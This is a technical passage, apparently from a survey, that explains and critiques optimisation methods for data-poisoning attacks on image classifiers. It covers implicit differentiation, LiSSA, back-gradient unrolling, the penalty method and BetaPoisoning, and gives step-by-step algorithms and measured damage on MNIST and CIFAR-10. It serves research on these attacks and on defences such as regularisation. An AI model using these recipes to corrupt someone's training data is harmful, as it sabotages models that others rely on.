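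$$\left(\tfrac14 - \tfrac{4}{11}\cdot\tfrac{7}{16},\;\; \tfrac12 + \tfrac{4}{11}\cdot\tfrac{6}{16}\right) = \left(\tfrac{1}{11}, \tfrac{7}{11}\right),$$

which is the exact solution, after two steps for two unknowns.

In general, the method guarantees an exact answer only after *p* steps, which would be 7,850 for a linear classifier on the ten MNIST digit classes. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) notes that, in practice, researchers stop much earlier and accept a close approximation.

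### What sets the number of iterations

How early the attacker can stop depends on the condition number κ, the largest eigenvalue of *H* divided by the smallest. When κ is 1, the quadratic is a round bowl, and as κ grows it stretches into a long, narrow valley. The number of conjugate gradient steps needed for a given accuracy grows at most in proportion to √κ. In the two-variable example, the eigenvalues are about 4.62 and 2.38, so κ is only about 1.9.

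Ridge regularisation adds λ to every eigenvalue, which hardly changes the large ones but moves the small ones away from zero. Without it, the smallest eigenvalue is 0 when a linear model has fewer training images than pixels. If the largest is 20, setting λ = 0.01 makes κ about 2,000 and √κ about 45. With λ = 0.0001, √κ is about 450, so the solver may need ten times as many steps. But the defender chooses λ. If the attacker uses a larger value, the solver finishes sooner but computes the hypergradient of a slightly different problem.

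The number of iterations also depends weakly on the number of pixels. An image with four times as many pixels of similar brightness has four times the squared length, so the largest eigenvalue of a linear model's Hessian grows roughly fourfold. If λ stays the same, √κ doubles. Going from MNIST to CIFAR-10 would then double the number of iterations, and each product would also take about four times as long.

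A small training set limits even this effect. In exact arithmetic, conjugate gradient needs no more steps than *H* has distinct eigenvalues. For a ridge-penalised logistic regression on 100 clean images and one poisoning image, *H* has at most 102 distinct eigenvalues, λ and one for each of the 101 directions in which the images add curvature. The limit is therefore 102 steps on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, although rounding errors can add a few more.

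### Sampling the training data

Each conjugate gradient step goes through all *n* training examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, wanted to avoid this for large data sets. An influence function estimates how a model's predictions would change if one training example were missing or slightly different, and its formula for a changed example is the same as the poisoning hypergradient. Koh and Liang adapted a stochastic method, usually called LiSSA, which draws one random training example *i* at each step and updates

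$$v_j = \nabla_w V + (I - H_i)\, v_{j-1}.$$

Here *H*<sub>i</sub> is the Hessian of the loss on that example alone. On average *H*<sub>i</sub> equals *H*, and the solution of *Hv* = ∇<sub>w</sub>*V* is the only vector that the average update leaves unchanged.

Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 updates each on all ten MNIST digits, with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters. The ten runs used 50,000 single-example products in total, fewer than conjugate gradient needs for one iteration. When Koh and Liang then removed influential training images one at a time and retrained, the changes in test loss closely matched the predictions. Even a single run identified the most influential images, though with more noise.

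This speed comes with several drawbacks. The estimate is random, so the attacker has to average repeated runs to steady it. The updates diverge if the curvature is too large, so she has to scale the loss down first, often by trial and error. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) estimates some properties of a Hessian without storing it, by random sketching that uses only Hessian-vector products. Each step also makes less progress than a step of conjugate gradient, which found the exact answer to the example above in two steps. If she divides the example matrix by 5 and uses it in full at each step, the error roughly halves every time, and she needs eight steps to guarantee that it falls below 1% of its starting size.

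*Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) proves that LiSSA's updates are identical to those of stochastic gradient descent on the same bowl-shaped function, which explains why each step needs little computation but is noisy. The result also suggests that sampling offers little benefit to most of the attacks described so far, which use 100 to 1,000 training images. With 1,000 images, 50,000 single-example products take about as much computation as 50 full iterations of conjugate gradient.

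Later work on larger models is more critical of how much computation the method needs. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points out that every product takes at least as much computation as a gradient and that accurate results often need thousands of iterations. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) repeats this assessment and adds that, with a step size α, the usual recursion converges to the solution divided by α. This factor matters if the attacker multiplies the gradient by a fixed step size, but not if the attack uses only the gradient's sign or direction.

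Other methods replace the iterations. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* builds on KFAC, which approximates the curvature of each network layer by a product of two small matrices that are easy to invert. The layered structure of a network also allows an exact solution without forming the whole Hessian. But an exact solver helps only if the Hessian and the validation gradient are computed on a properly trained model.

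### How unfinished training corrupts the gradient

If training stops early, the attacker evaluates *H*, *G* and ∇<sub>w</sub>*V* at parameters that are not at the minimum, so the implicit formula can give a wrong result even if she solves the linear system exactly.

The line-fitting example shows how wrong the result can be. With the poisoning point at *x* = 1, the trained slope is 0 and the true hypergradient is 1. At any other slope *w*, the formula gives (2*w* + 1)(1 − *w*). Suppose training starts from *w* = −1 and uses gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, which multiplies *w* by 0.8 at each step.

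| Training steps | Slope *w* | Computed hypergradient |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −1.000 | −2.00 |
| 3 | −0.512 | −0.04 |
| 5 | −0.328 | 0.46 |
| 10 | −0.107 | 0.87 |
| 20 | −0.012 | 0.99 |
| Converged | 0 | 1.00 |

An attacker who stops training after three steps or fewer moves the poisoning point in the wrong direction. After ten steps the direction is right but the gradient is 13% too small.

*Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo, 2023) bounds this error for problems where every training step multiplies the parameters' distance from the solution by at most ρ, with ρ < 1. The bound on the error in *v* is the remaining distance times a constant, part of which grows as 1/(1 − ρ)². This factor is 25 in the line-fitting example, where ρ is 0.8, and 10,000 when ρ is 0.99. The linear solver's error enters the bound on the hypergradient separately, so extra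 solver iterations cannot make up for poor training.

The parameters can also be far from the minimum when the training gradient is small. With a ridge penalty of λ on a convex loss, the distance to the minimum can be as large as the length of the gradient divided by λ. If training stops when the gradient's length falls to 0.001, the parameters may be 0.1 away with λ = 0.01, and 10 away with λ = 0.0001. Training converges slowest in the directions with the least curvature, which are also the directions that *H*<sup>−1</sup> magnifies most.

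Grazzi and colleagues also ran a poisoning experiment in which more accurate hypergradients did more damage for the same amount of computation. Their attacker adds noise to 9,000 of 45,000 MNIST training images without changing the labels, which means choosing 7,056,000 pixel values. The target is a linear classifier, and every method may use two million single-example gradients and Hessian-vector products. They tried 200 random settings for each method and kept the most damaging. The three methods that took hundreds of training steps per hypergradient reduced test accuracy to 77–78%, while the three that took only one training step left it at 83–91%.

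Another cause of that gap is that two of the one-step methods computed *G*<sup>⊤</sup>*v* on a single batch of 90 images, so each update moved only the few poisoned images in that batch. The third method, which used the whole training set and reached 83%, is the fairer comparison. One of the batch methods ran 85 iterations on the linear system per training step and still did no better than the one that ran a single iteration, as expected from the bound. The most damaging method used 418 training steps and 2,477 solver steps per hypergradient, so its budget allowed only about four updates of the images.

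### Negative curvature, hinges and retraining

Conjugate gradient also needs a Hessian whose eigenvalues are all positive. If a neural network has not reached a minimum, its Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, and then the quadratic function that conjugate gradient tries to minimise has no minimum. Koh and Liang met this problem in a small convolutional network that had not converged after 500,000 training iterations. They added 0.01 to every diagonal entry of the Hessian, and the predicted effects of removing training images still had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual effects. This is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, and ranking whole images is an easier test than finding the right direction for each pixel.

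The loss must have useful second derivatives too. The hinge loss of an SVM consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and does not indicate how close an example is to the corner where they meet. When Koh and Liang used it directly, they greatly overestimated the influence of training points. When they replaced the hinge with a smooth curve for this calculation only, the correlation between their estimates and the results of retraining rose to 0.95.

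None of these methods lets the attacker skip retraining. In their own attack on image classifiers, Koh and Liang retrained the model after each of 100 steps. The attacker can shorten each run with a warm start, beginning from the parameters found at the previous step, and she can also start from the previous *v*. In the experiment by Grazzi and colleagues, the best method with a warm start reached 76.8% accuracy and the best without one reached 78.1%, a small advantage.

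Carnerero-Cano and colleagues give the time to compute one hypergradient with conjugate gradient as O((*T* + √κ)*p*), where *T* is the number of training steps needed to reach the minimum and κ is the condition number. For plain gradient descent on a convex loss, *T* grows in proportion to κ. If κ is 2,000, training can therefore take thousands of steps, while the linear solver takes hundreds.

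## Can the attacker stop training early and still get a useful gradient?

Implicit differentiation gives the correct hypergradient only at the end of training, which can be thousands of steps away. With unrolling, the attacker instead fixes a number of training steps, *T*, treats them as one function from the poisoning point to the model's parameters, and differentiates through it. This gives the exact gradient of the validation loss after *T* steps, even if training is far from finished.

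### Differentiating through the training steps

Suppose that training is gradient descent with a fixed step size η, from starting parameters *w*<sub>0</sub> that do not depend on the poisoning point:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x_c, w_t).$$

When the attacker moves *x*<sub>c</sub>, the next parameters change for two reasons. The training gradient changes, and so do the current parameters, which earlier steps have already shifted. The chain rule adds the two effects:

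$$\frac{\partial w_{t+1}}{\partial x_c} = (I - \eta H_t)\,\frac{\partial w_t}{\partial x_c} - \eta\, G_t.$$

*H*<sub>t</sub> and *G*<sub>t</sub> are the Hessian and the table *G* at the parameters *w*<sub>t</sub>. The formula multiplies by the Hessian without inverting it, so it also works where the Hessian has no inverse.

A model with one parameter shows how the derivative builds up. Let the training loss be *a*(*w* − *x*)²/2, which has its minimum at *w* = *x*, so the exact derivative of the trained parameter with respect to *x* is 1. Start at *w* = 0 and choose the step size so that η*a* = 0.1. Every step then closes a tenth of the remaining distance, and after *T* steps

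$$w_T = (1 - 0.9^T)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial w_T}{\partial x} = 1 - 0.9^T.$$

The derivative is 0.65 after *T* = 10 training steps and 0.998 after *T* = 60. An attacker who stops after ten steps gets a gradient with the right sign and about two thirds of the right length. If she rescales every gradient to a fixed length anyway, the error in length has no effect.

With many parameters, the shortfall in each direction depends on the curvature. On a quadratic loss, unrolling *T* steps captures a fraction 1 − (1 − η*h*)<sup>*T*</sup> of the response in a direction with curvature *h*. After 60 steps, this is 0.998 where η*h* is 0.1, but only 0.45 where it is 0.01 and 0.06 where it is 0.001. Truncation underweights the flat directions, so it changes the hypergradient's direction as well as its length. A ridge penalty limits this error by keeping the curvature in every direction at λ or above.

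### Running training in reverse

The attacker can apply the chain rule forwards or backwards through training. If she works forwards, she carries a table with *p* rows and *d* columns and computes one Hessian-vector product per pixel at every step. If she works backwards from the validation loss, she carries only a vector with *p* entries, but she needs the parameters from every training step in reverse order, and ordinary training overwrites them.

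She could store them all. Muñoz-González and colleagues instead reconstruct them by undoing the training steps one at a time, a technique they took from research on tuning hyperparameters. Their back-gradient algorithm works as follows:

1. Train for *T* steps of gradient descent and keep only the final parameters, *w*<sub>T</sub>.
2. Create a vector *dx* with one zero per pixel, and set a second vector, *dw*, to the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the parameters at *w*<sub>T</sub>.
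3. Subtract η*G*<sup>⊤</sup>*dw* from *dx*. This adds the effect that the poisoning point had through one training step.
4. Subtract η*H* *dw* from *dw*. The vector now measures how the validation loss depends on the parameters one step earlier.
5. Compute the training gradient and add η times this gradient to the parameters, which undoes the step.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until all *T* training steps are undone. The vector *dx* is then the hypergradient.

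In the one-parameter example, *G* is −*a* and *H* is *a*. Each round adds a tenth of *dw* to *dx* and multiplies *dw* by 0.9. If *dw* starts at 1, the total added to *dx* after *T* rounds is 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 and so on, which again equals 1 − 0.9<sup>*T*</sup>.

Each round requires one Hessian-vector product, one training gradient and a product with *G* that involves only the poisoning image. The whole hypergradient therefore takes a small multiple of the computation needed for *T* training steps.

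The reversal is only approximate, because the published algorithm uses the gradient at the later parameters. Undoing a step exactly would require the gradient at the earlier parameters, which the attacker does not yet have. In the example, training multiplies the distance to *x* by 0.9, so the exact reverse step would multiply it by 1.11, while the algorithm multiplies it by 1.1. After 60 reversed steps, the algorithm puts the starting point at 0.45*x* instead of 0. This error is harmless here because *G* and *H* are the same everywhere. In logistic regression or a neural network they vary, so the algorithm evaluates them at slightly wrong parameters. Exact reversal, however, magnifies rounding errors. Where η*h* is 0.5, each reversed step doubles them, and 60 steps multiply them by about 10<sup>18</sup>, which is too much for standard double precision to give a usable result.

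At the scale of the 2017 experiments, the attacker could also have stored the parameters. Sixty copies take 3.8 megabytes for a linear classifier of all ten digits and 216 megabytes for the network with 450,000 parameters. The memory saved by not storing them becomes important in longer training runs and larger networks.

### When a short run points the wrong way

The unrolled gradient is exact for a defender who trains for *T* steps from the same starting point. Most defenders train for longer, and for them the gradient can be badly wrong. In the line-fitting example from the previous sections, with the poisoning point at *x* = 1 and training from *w* = −1, the true hypergradient after full training is 1.

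| Training steps | Implicit formula | Unrolling |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.42 |
| 5 | 0.46 | −0.20 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Unrolling needs more steps than the implicit formula here, and after five steps its gradient still has the wrong sign. Moving the poisoning point to the right increases the curvature of the training loss, so the model leaves its poor starting point faster. If the defender stopped training after five steps, this move would improve the model. After full training, the faster start no longer matters, and the move makes the model worse.

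The attacker can avoid most of the problem by starting from parameters that are already trained. If training begins at *w* = 0, the solution for *x* = 1, unrolling gives a gradient of 1 − 0.8<sup>*T*</sup>, which is 0.49 after three steps and 0.89 after ten. The gradient is too small, but it has the right sign from the first step.

More steps do not always make a better attack either. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues warn that too few steps (a small *T*) approximate the gradient poorly. A large *T* brings the gradient closer to its exact value but risks overfitting, where the poisoning points exploit peculiarities of the attacker's validation set.

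### The first results on MNIST

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested back-gradient optimisation on logistic regression with all ten MNIST digits. They drew ten random splits, each with 1,000 training, 1,000 validation and 8,000 test images, and computed each hypergradient from 60 training steps. Sixty optimised images, just under 6% of the training set, almost doubled the test error. Random label flips raised it much less. The optimised images raised the error by a similar amount for most digits, although some, such as 5, were easier to poison.

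In another experiment, the attacker wanted the model to read 8s as 3s and did not care about the other digits. Her validation set contained only 8s labelled as 3s, and she minimised the loss on it instead of maximising it. Her poisoning points started as 3s labelled as 8s and 8s labelled as 3s. With at most 40 of these points, less than 4% of the training set, the error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, and the model read most of the misclassified 8s as 3s. The error on 3s rose slightly as a side effect.

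The number of training steps did not rise with the number of features in these experiments. For logistic regression, the researchers used 100 steps on spam with 54 features and on ransomware with 400, but only 60 on MNIST with 784. The step size also affects how many steps are enough, so this is only weak evidence that more pixels don't require longer unrolling.

The attack on a convolutional network was much less successful. The network had over 450,000 parameters and learned to distinguish 1s, 5s and 6s from 1,000 training images. The attacker optimised ten poisoning points, one at a time, in two passes over the set. Over five random splits, the error rose slightly, but the increase was not significant. In the same setting, the attack raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it to 2.1%.

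Both models received images with 784 pixels, so the number of features cannot explain the difference between them. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that deep networks may be more resilient when only a very small share of the training data is poisoned. But the optimised images for the network looked the same as the originals, while those for logistic regression had visibly changed. The attack on the network may have failed because the optimiser barely changed the pixels, in which case a better optimiser might have done more damage. One small experiment with ten poisoning points is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

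### Replacing training with a penalty

Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, proposed a method that needs neither a training history nor a linear solver. The attacker treats the parameters as free variables and adds a penalty for any parameters at which the training gradient is not zero. With *V* for the validation loss, her problem becomes

$$\min_{x_c,\,w}\; -V(w) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\big\lVert \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x_c, w)\big\rVert^2 .$$

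The attacker takes *T* gradient steps on the parameters, then one on the poisoning points, and repeats this while gradually raising γ, the weight of the penalty. The parameters carry over from round to round, so she never restarts training.

At the best parameters for a given poisoning point, the two terms balance, so γ*H*∇<sub>w</sub>𝓛 = ∇<sub>w</sub>*V*. Multiplying the small remaining training gradient by γ therefore gives the vector *v* that conjugate gradient would find by solving *Hv* = ∇<sub>w</sub>*V*. Differentiating the penalty with respect to the pixels then multiplies *v* by *G*<sup>⊤</sup> and gives the hypergradient with its sign reversed, as minimisation requires. In the line-fitting example at *x* = 1, the method gives 0.94 with γ = 10 and 0.995 with γ = 100.

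A zero training gradient does not guarantee a minimum in a neural network, so Mehra and Hamm add a small multiple of the training loss itself to the parameter updates and reduce that multiple as the search goes on.

The first comparison of the solvers used artificial problems with known answers. On one of them, the penalty method found the answer with one parameter step per round, while approximately solving the linear system required at least ten. Unrolling required more than ten, and with too few steps it settled on wrong answers.

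Another of these problems shows how that can happen. In each of its ten coordinates, training sets *v* = 1 − *u*, and the outer problem minimises *u*² + *v*², so the answer is *u* = ½. If a truncated gradient captures only half of the response of *v*, the search stops at *u* = ⅓. Truncation does somewhat less harm in poisoning, because the attacker's objective has no direct term like *u*² that the truncated part must balance. But it can still shift where the search stops if it affects some parameter directions more than others.

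Mehra and Hamm then repeated the 2017 experiment with ten digits and 1,000 training images. They trained the model on clean data first, used 20 parameter steps per round, and measured the damage on a new model trained for 10,000 passes over the poisoned data. The approximate implicit method used 20 training steps and 20 solver steps per hypergradient. Without poisoning, test accuracy was 87%.

| Poisoning points | Random label flips | Unrolling (2017 figures) | Approximate implicit method | Penalty method |
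|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 86.7% | 85% | 82.1% | 83.3% |
| 3% | 85.2% | 82% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| 6% | 84.6% | 79% | 66.9% | 67.6% |

The attack that turns 8s into 3s shows a similar gap. At 4% poisoning, it succeeded on 61% of the 8s using the penalty method and 60% using the implicit method, compared with 35% in the 2017 figures.

The comparison with unrolling is not controlled, because Mehra and Hamm copied those figures from the 2017 paper instead of rerunning the method. Some of the gap may come from starting with a trained model or from making more updates. They ran the other two methods themselves and found that both did almost the same damage, but the penalty method was faster. The 2017 attack was also far from the limit of what 60 images can do. It raised the error to 21%, while later solvers with the same 47,040 pixel values to choose raised it to about 33%.

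The test also supports early stopping. Training the attacker's model for only twenty steps at a time produced images that did lasting damage to a model trained for 10,000 passes, probably because the attacker's model had already trained on clean data and stayed close to a solution.

### Moving hundreds of images at once

In *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020) unrolled training to optimise poisoning points in batches of 17 images. They fixed each batch before starting the next, until the attacker controlled 85 of the 512 training examples. On MNIST, each batch contained 13,328 pixel values. By 2023, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had raised the batch to 350 images, or 274,400 values on MNIST and 1,075,200 on CIFAR-10, with up to 1,750 poisoning points among 5,000 training images. Both sets of experiments ran on the same kind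 of desktop machine, with two 11-gigabyte consumer graphics cards.

The 2023 paper counts the computation and memory each method needs for one hypergradient. The table leaves out the hyperparameter terms, and *T* is the number of training steps.

| Method | Time grows with | Memory grows with | Must training converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting the Hessian | *p*³ | *p*² | Yes |
| Conjugate gradient | (*T* + √κ)*p* | *qd* + *p* | Yes |
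| Unrolling, backwards | *Tp* | *qd* + *Tp* | No |
| Unrolling, forwards | *qdTp* | *qdp* | No |

The number of features *d* never appears with a power above one, and it multiplies everything else only when the attacker unrolls forwards. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, with 198,785 parameters, the forward method would need a table of 1.7 terabytes at 8 bytes per entry. The backward method needs about 1.3 gigabytes for 800 training steps. Nearly all of that holds the history of the parameters, which this version stores instead of reconstructing, and the pixels of all 350 images take up less than 1%.

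The time for backward unrolling depends somewhat on the size of the poisoning points, although Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that it does not. Elsewhere they note that multiplying by *G*<sup>⊤</sup> takes time proportional to *p* or *qd*, whichever is larger, and for logistic regression on MNIST *qd* is about 350 times as large as *p*. In their models, the number of parameters also grows with the number of pixels. But the growth is linear in each case, and the product with *G*<sup>⊤</sup> involves only the 350 poisoning images, while each training gradient involves all 5,000.

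Their settings also give a rough idea of how many gradients the attack needs as images get larger:

| Data and model | *d* | *p* | Training steps per hypergradient | Updates per batch of images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 784 | 785 | 140 | 140 |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 3,072 | 3,073 | 500 | 120 |
| MNIST, neural network | 784 | 25,393 | 700 | 180 |
| CIFAR-10, neural network | 3,072 | 198,785 | 800 | 120 |

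The researchers used fewer updates on CIFAR-10, even though its images have almost four times as many pixels. They chose the update counts in advance and did not measure when the attack converged, so the table shows only what they considered sufficient. They did increase the training steps for logistic regression, from 140 to 500. The step size on CIFAR-10 was ten times smaller, which fits the larger curvature that comes with more pixels.

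The test conditions for the finished attack favoured unrolling. In the 2023 tests, the defender used the same step size and number of steps as the attacker's calculation. For logistic regression, the defender also started from the same point, so the attacker's gradient was exact. The 2020 tests were a little harder. For logistic regression on MNIST, the defender trained on small batches with a step size ten times smaller, for 200 passes over the data. The step size multiplied by the number of updates came to 16, compared with 15 in the attacker's calculation, so the defender followed a different optimisation path but trained for about as long.

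In both papers, the attacker anticipates that the defender may use trusted data to choose the strength of regularisation. The error still rose only moderately against such a defender, but much more where regularisation was weak or absent. In the 2020 experiment on a network that classified dogs and fish from 2,048 precomputed features, the error reached 12% when poisoning points made up 16.6% of the data. A very strong fixed penalty also limited the attack, but it reduced the model's accuracy when there was no attack. In the 2023 paper, regularisation helped neural networks more than logistic regression. The damage an attacker can do with a given number of pixels thus depends heavily on how the defender trains the model.

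### Seven million variables

Grazzi and colleagues used implicit differentiation to attack 9,000 MNIST images, optimising seven million pixel values, 150 times as many as in the largest MNIST attack of 2017. The attacker's whole budget is equivalent to about 44 passes over the training images, yet about four updates were enough to lower test accuracy to about 77%.

Each of the four updates gave a useful direction for all seven million values together. This suggests that the number of variables is not the main barrier, since an attack of this size should otherwise have failed or needed far more computation than the smaller ones. Nearly all the computation went into training the model and solving the linear system, and neither takes longer when the attacker perturbs more of the existing images. The KFAC-based solver of 2026 likewise saves computation on the curvature without reducing the number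 of pixels.

The result is limited as evidence because the target was a linear classifier, for which training is convex, and the attacker controlled a fifth of the training set. More images gave her more influence over the model as well as more variables to optimise, so the damage is not comparable with that of 60 injected images. It is also not known how close four updates came to the best possible attack. The experiment shows that an attacker can compute and use a gradient over millions of pixels, but a good optimum in a space that large may still be hard to find.

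## Does optimising fewer variables per image work as well?

The attacks described so far treat every pixel as a free variable. An attacker can instead restrict the poisoning image to a family described by *k* numbers, with *k* far below *d*, and optimise only those numbers. For example, she might construct the image as a weighted sum of 15 real images and optimise only the weights. An MNIST poisoning image then has 15 unknowns instead of 784.

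### Passing a pixel gradient to fewer numbers

Write β for the *k* numbers and *x*<sub>c</sub> = ψ(β) for the image they produce. The chain rule turns a gradient over pixels into a gradient over β:

$$\nabla_{\beta} V = J^{\top}\, \nabla_{x_c} V.$$

*J* is a table with *d* rows and *k* columns that gives how much each pixel changes with each number. If the poisoning image is a weighted sum of *k* fixed images, the columns of *J* are those images, and the derivative for each weight is the dot product of its image with the pixel gradient. For 15 weights on MNIST, this takes 11,760 multiplications, which is negligible compared with training the model.

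The formula still uses the pixel gradient, so the saving depends on how the attacker obtains it. With finite differences the saving is large, because she can test the *k* numbers directly and needs 16 training runs per step instead of 785. With forward unrolling, using 30 numbers per image would shrink the table for the previous section's batch of 350 CIFAR-10 images from 1.7 terabytes to 17 gigabytes. But implicit differentiation and backward unrolling compute the derivatives for all pixels together, so one gradient takes almost as long for 15 variables as for 784.

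Optimising fewer variables may not take fewer steps. Suppose the objective curves equally in every pixel direction, so that gradient ascent on the pixels can go straight to the peak. If the attacker instead builds her image as a weighted sum of 15 images of length 1, and each pair has a dot product of 0.5, the curvature over the 15 weights varies by a factor of 16 between directions. Images of the same digit overlap a lot, so ascent on their weights can be slower than ascent on the pixels.

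The restriction also weakens the attack if the best poisoning image lies outside the family. If the validation loss changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between images, the best image in the family falls short of the highest achievable loss by at most *L* times the distance from the best image overall to the nearest member of the family. The attacker knows neither quantity in advance, but she can make a rough check by computing one pixel gradient and measuring how much of its length remains after projection onto the directions in which an image can change within the family. For a direction unrelated to the family, the typical share is √(*k*/*d*), which is 14% for 15 numbers on MNIST and 10% for 30 on CIFAR-10. If nothing remains, the restricted search stops even though changing individual pixels would still raise the loss.

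Sums of real images should do better than an unrelated family of images, at least against linear models. For a linear SVM, the hypergradient is a weighted sum of margin support vectors and validation images, so an attacker who starts from a real image and never hits the pixel limits produces only weighted sums of real images. Restricting her to sums of all the images that appear in those gradients would not weaken the attack, but restricting her to sums of only 15 random images may weaken it a lot.

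### BetaPoisoning

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, based their BetaPoisoning attack on such sums. They also changed the attacker's objective. The attacker looks for where images of one class, the target class, lie most densely and puts an image with a different label there, instead of maximising the validation loss of a retrained model.

She estimates the density from the *N* validation images of the target class, using a Gaussian kernel:

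$$P(x_c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_c - x_i\rVert^2}{h}\right).$$

Each validation image contributes a smooth bump that is highest at the image itself. The width *h* is the average distance between pairs of these images. The model's parameters do not appear, so the attacker needs neither the training set nor a trained model. The attack runs as follows:

1. Choose a target class and a different label for the poisoning image. Cinà and colleagues chose both at random.
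2. Draw *k* random validation images of the target class, called prototypes.
3. Give each prototype a random weight between 0 and 1.
4. Add up the weighted prototypes and clip every pixel to the permitted range.
5. Compute the gradient of the density with respect to the weights, and move the weights by 0.01 times this gradient.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the density changes by less than 0.00001, then inject the image with the wrong label.

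Every poisoning image gets a fresh draw of prototypes.

Take a target class with only two validation images of three pixels each, (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.6), and use both as prototypes. The distance between them is 1, so *h* = 1. With starting weights of 1 and 0.5, the poisoning image is (0.8, 0.9, 0.3). Its squared distances from the two prototypes are 0.18 and 0.82, so the density is

$$\tfrac12\left(e^{-0.18} + e^{-0.82}\right) = \tfrac12\,(0.835 + 0.440) = 0.638.$$

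The gradient over the three pixels is (−0.352, −0.383, −0.118). Its dot products with the two prototypes are −0.51 and −0.30, so the first update lowers the weights to about 0.995 and 0.497. Further updates move both weights towards ½, where the image is (0.4, 0.6, 0.3) and the density is 0.779. This is also the maximum density over all three pixels, so in this example the attacker can do as well by optimising the two weights as by optimising the three pixels.

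Something similar holds in general. Where the gradient of the density is zero, the image satisfies

$$x_c = \frac{\sum_i K_i\, x_i}{\sum_i K_i}, \qquad K_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_c - x_i\rVert^2}{h}\right),$$

so every peak is a weighted average of the target-class images, in which the nearest images count most. The family of weighted sums suits this objective unusually well. With all *N* images as prototypes it would contain every peak, and with *k* of them the attacker loses only what the others would have added.

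If a linear classifier puts all the images being averaged on the "4" side of its boundary, it must put their average there too. So if the average is labelled "0", no linear classifier can match all the labels. This holds only approximately for the training images, because the prototypes come from the validation set. With enough such points, training shifts the boundary into the target class. A non-linear model can curve its boundary around a small cluster. Cinà and colleagues left attacks on non-linear classifiers to future work.

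### How much damage a few coefficients did

The digit experiments used 4 against 0 and 9 against 8, with 400 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test images. For CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues chose frogs against ships and horses against ships, the two pairs that a linear model classified best without poisoning, with 300 training, 500 validation and 1,000 test images. They attacked linear SVMs and logistic regression, each with strong and weak regularisation, and averaged the results over five runs. They compared their attack with random label flips and with two bilevel attacks that optimise every pixel, using Biggio and colleagues' attack on the SVMs and Demontis and colleagues' attack on logistic regression.

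Accuracy fell steadily as the share of poisoning points rose to 20%. Cinà and colleagues judge BetaPoisoning comparable with the bilevel attacks on MNIST, and sometimes better against weakly regularised models. They report consistent results on CIFAR-10. BetaPoisoning also ran much faster than the bilevel attacks, and it did more damage than random label flips to SVMs that distinguished three digits (3, 5 and 7 in one test, and 0, 4 and 9 in another).

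This is a good result for an attacker who sees neither the training data nor the model, since the bilevel attackers see both. It is also a little suspicious, because the bilevel attacks maximise the validation loss directly. With a perfect optimiser, they should do at least as much damage on the validation set as any other choice of poisoning images. Where BetaPoisoning did better, the bilevel search may have stopped at poor local optima, or its gains on the validation loss may not have carried over to test accuracy. Cinà and colleagues themselves show, in a two-dimensional example, that the densest region of a class lies far from the point that maximises the validation loss.

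They then varied the number of prototypes from 2 to 30, against a linear SVM with 15% poisoning:

| Data | Features (*d*) | Coefficients (*k*) that worked best or sufficed | *d* / *k* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, 4 against 0 | 784 | 15 | 52 |
| CIFAR-10, frog against ship | 3,072 | 30 | 102 |

More prototypes generally made stronger poisoning points. On CIFAR-10, the best number of prototypes was the largest tested, so a larger number, such as 40 or 100, might have worked better. In a full attack with 20% poisoning, these settings mean optimising 1,500 coefficients instead of 78,400 pixel values for 100 MNIST images, and 2,250 instead of 230,400 for 75 CIFAR-10 images.

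Cinà and colleagues conclude that the approach probably works with many more features than CIFAR-10 has, but the trend has a simpler explanation that has little to do with the number of features. The plain average of *k* random images of a class typically lies 1/√*k* times as far from the class mean as a single image does, which is 71% as far for two images, 26% for 15 and 18% for 30. If the attack works by placing wrong labels near the centre of a class, more prototypes help even without optimisation because they bring the image closer to the centre.

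### Fewer variables or an easier objective?

BetaPoisoning changes both the objective and the number of variables, so its results can't show how much each change contributed. Separating the two effects would take four attacks, one for each combination of objective and number of variables, and Cinà and colleagues ran two of them.

| Objective | All pixels | *k* coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss after retraining | Bilevel attacks | Not tested |
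| Density of the target class | Not tested | BetaPoisoning |

A count of operations suggests that most of the speed comes from the new objective. In the digit experiments, about 500 validation images belong to the target class, and one density gradient over the pixels takes roughly 784,000 multiplications. One pass of gradient descent over 500 training images takes about as many. A bilevel attacker may need many such passes for each gradient, and then has to solve a linear system.

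Optimising the coefficients, by contrast, makes each density gradient slightly slower to compute, because adding up 15 prototypes and passing the gradient back to their weights takes another 24,000 multiplications, about 3% more. The attacker could make the gradient faster to compute by calculating the dot products between all the images once and then working only with *k* numbers, but the algorithm forms and clips the full image at every step. Any saving from fewer variables must therefore come from taking fewer steps, an effect the published comparison does not isolate.

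The missing attack in the upper right of the table would be more informative. If optimising 15 coefficients against the true validation loss did as much damage as optimising 784 pixels, most of those 784 variables would be unnecessary. The attack would probably still be slow, because it would retrain the model at every step. For the other row, a useful control would be to inject plain averages of 15 random images. If these did as much damage as BetaPoisoning, the density search would also be unnecessary.

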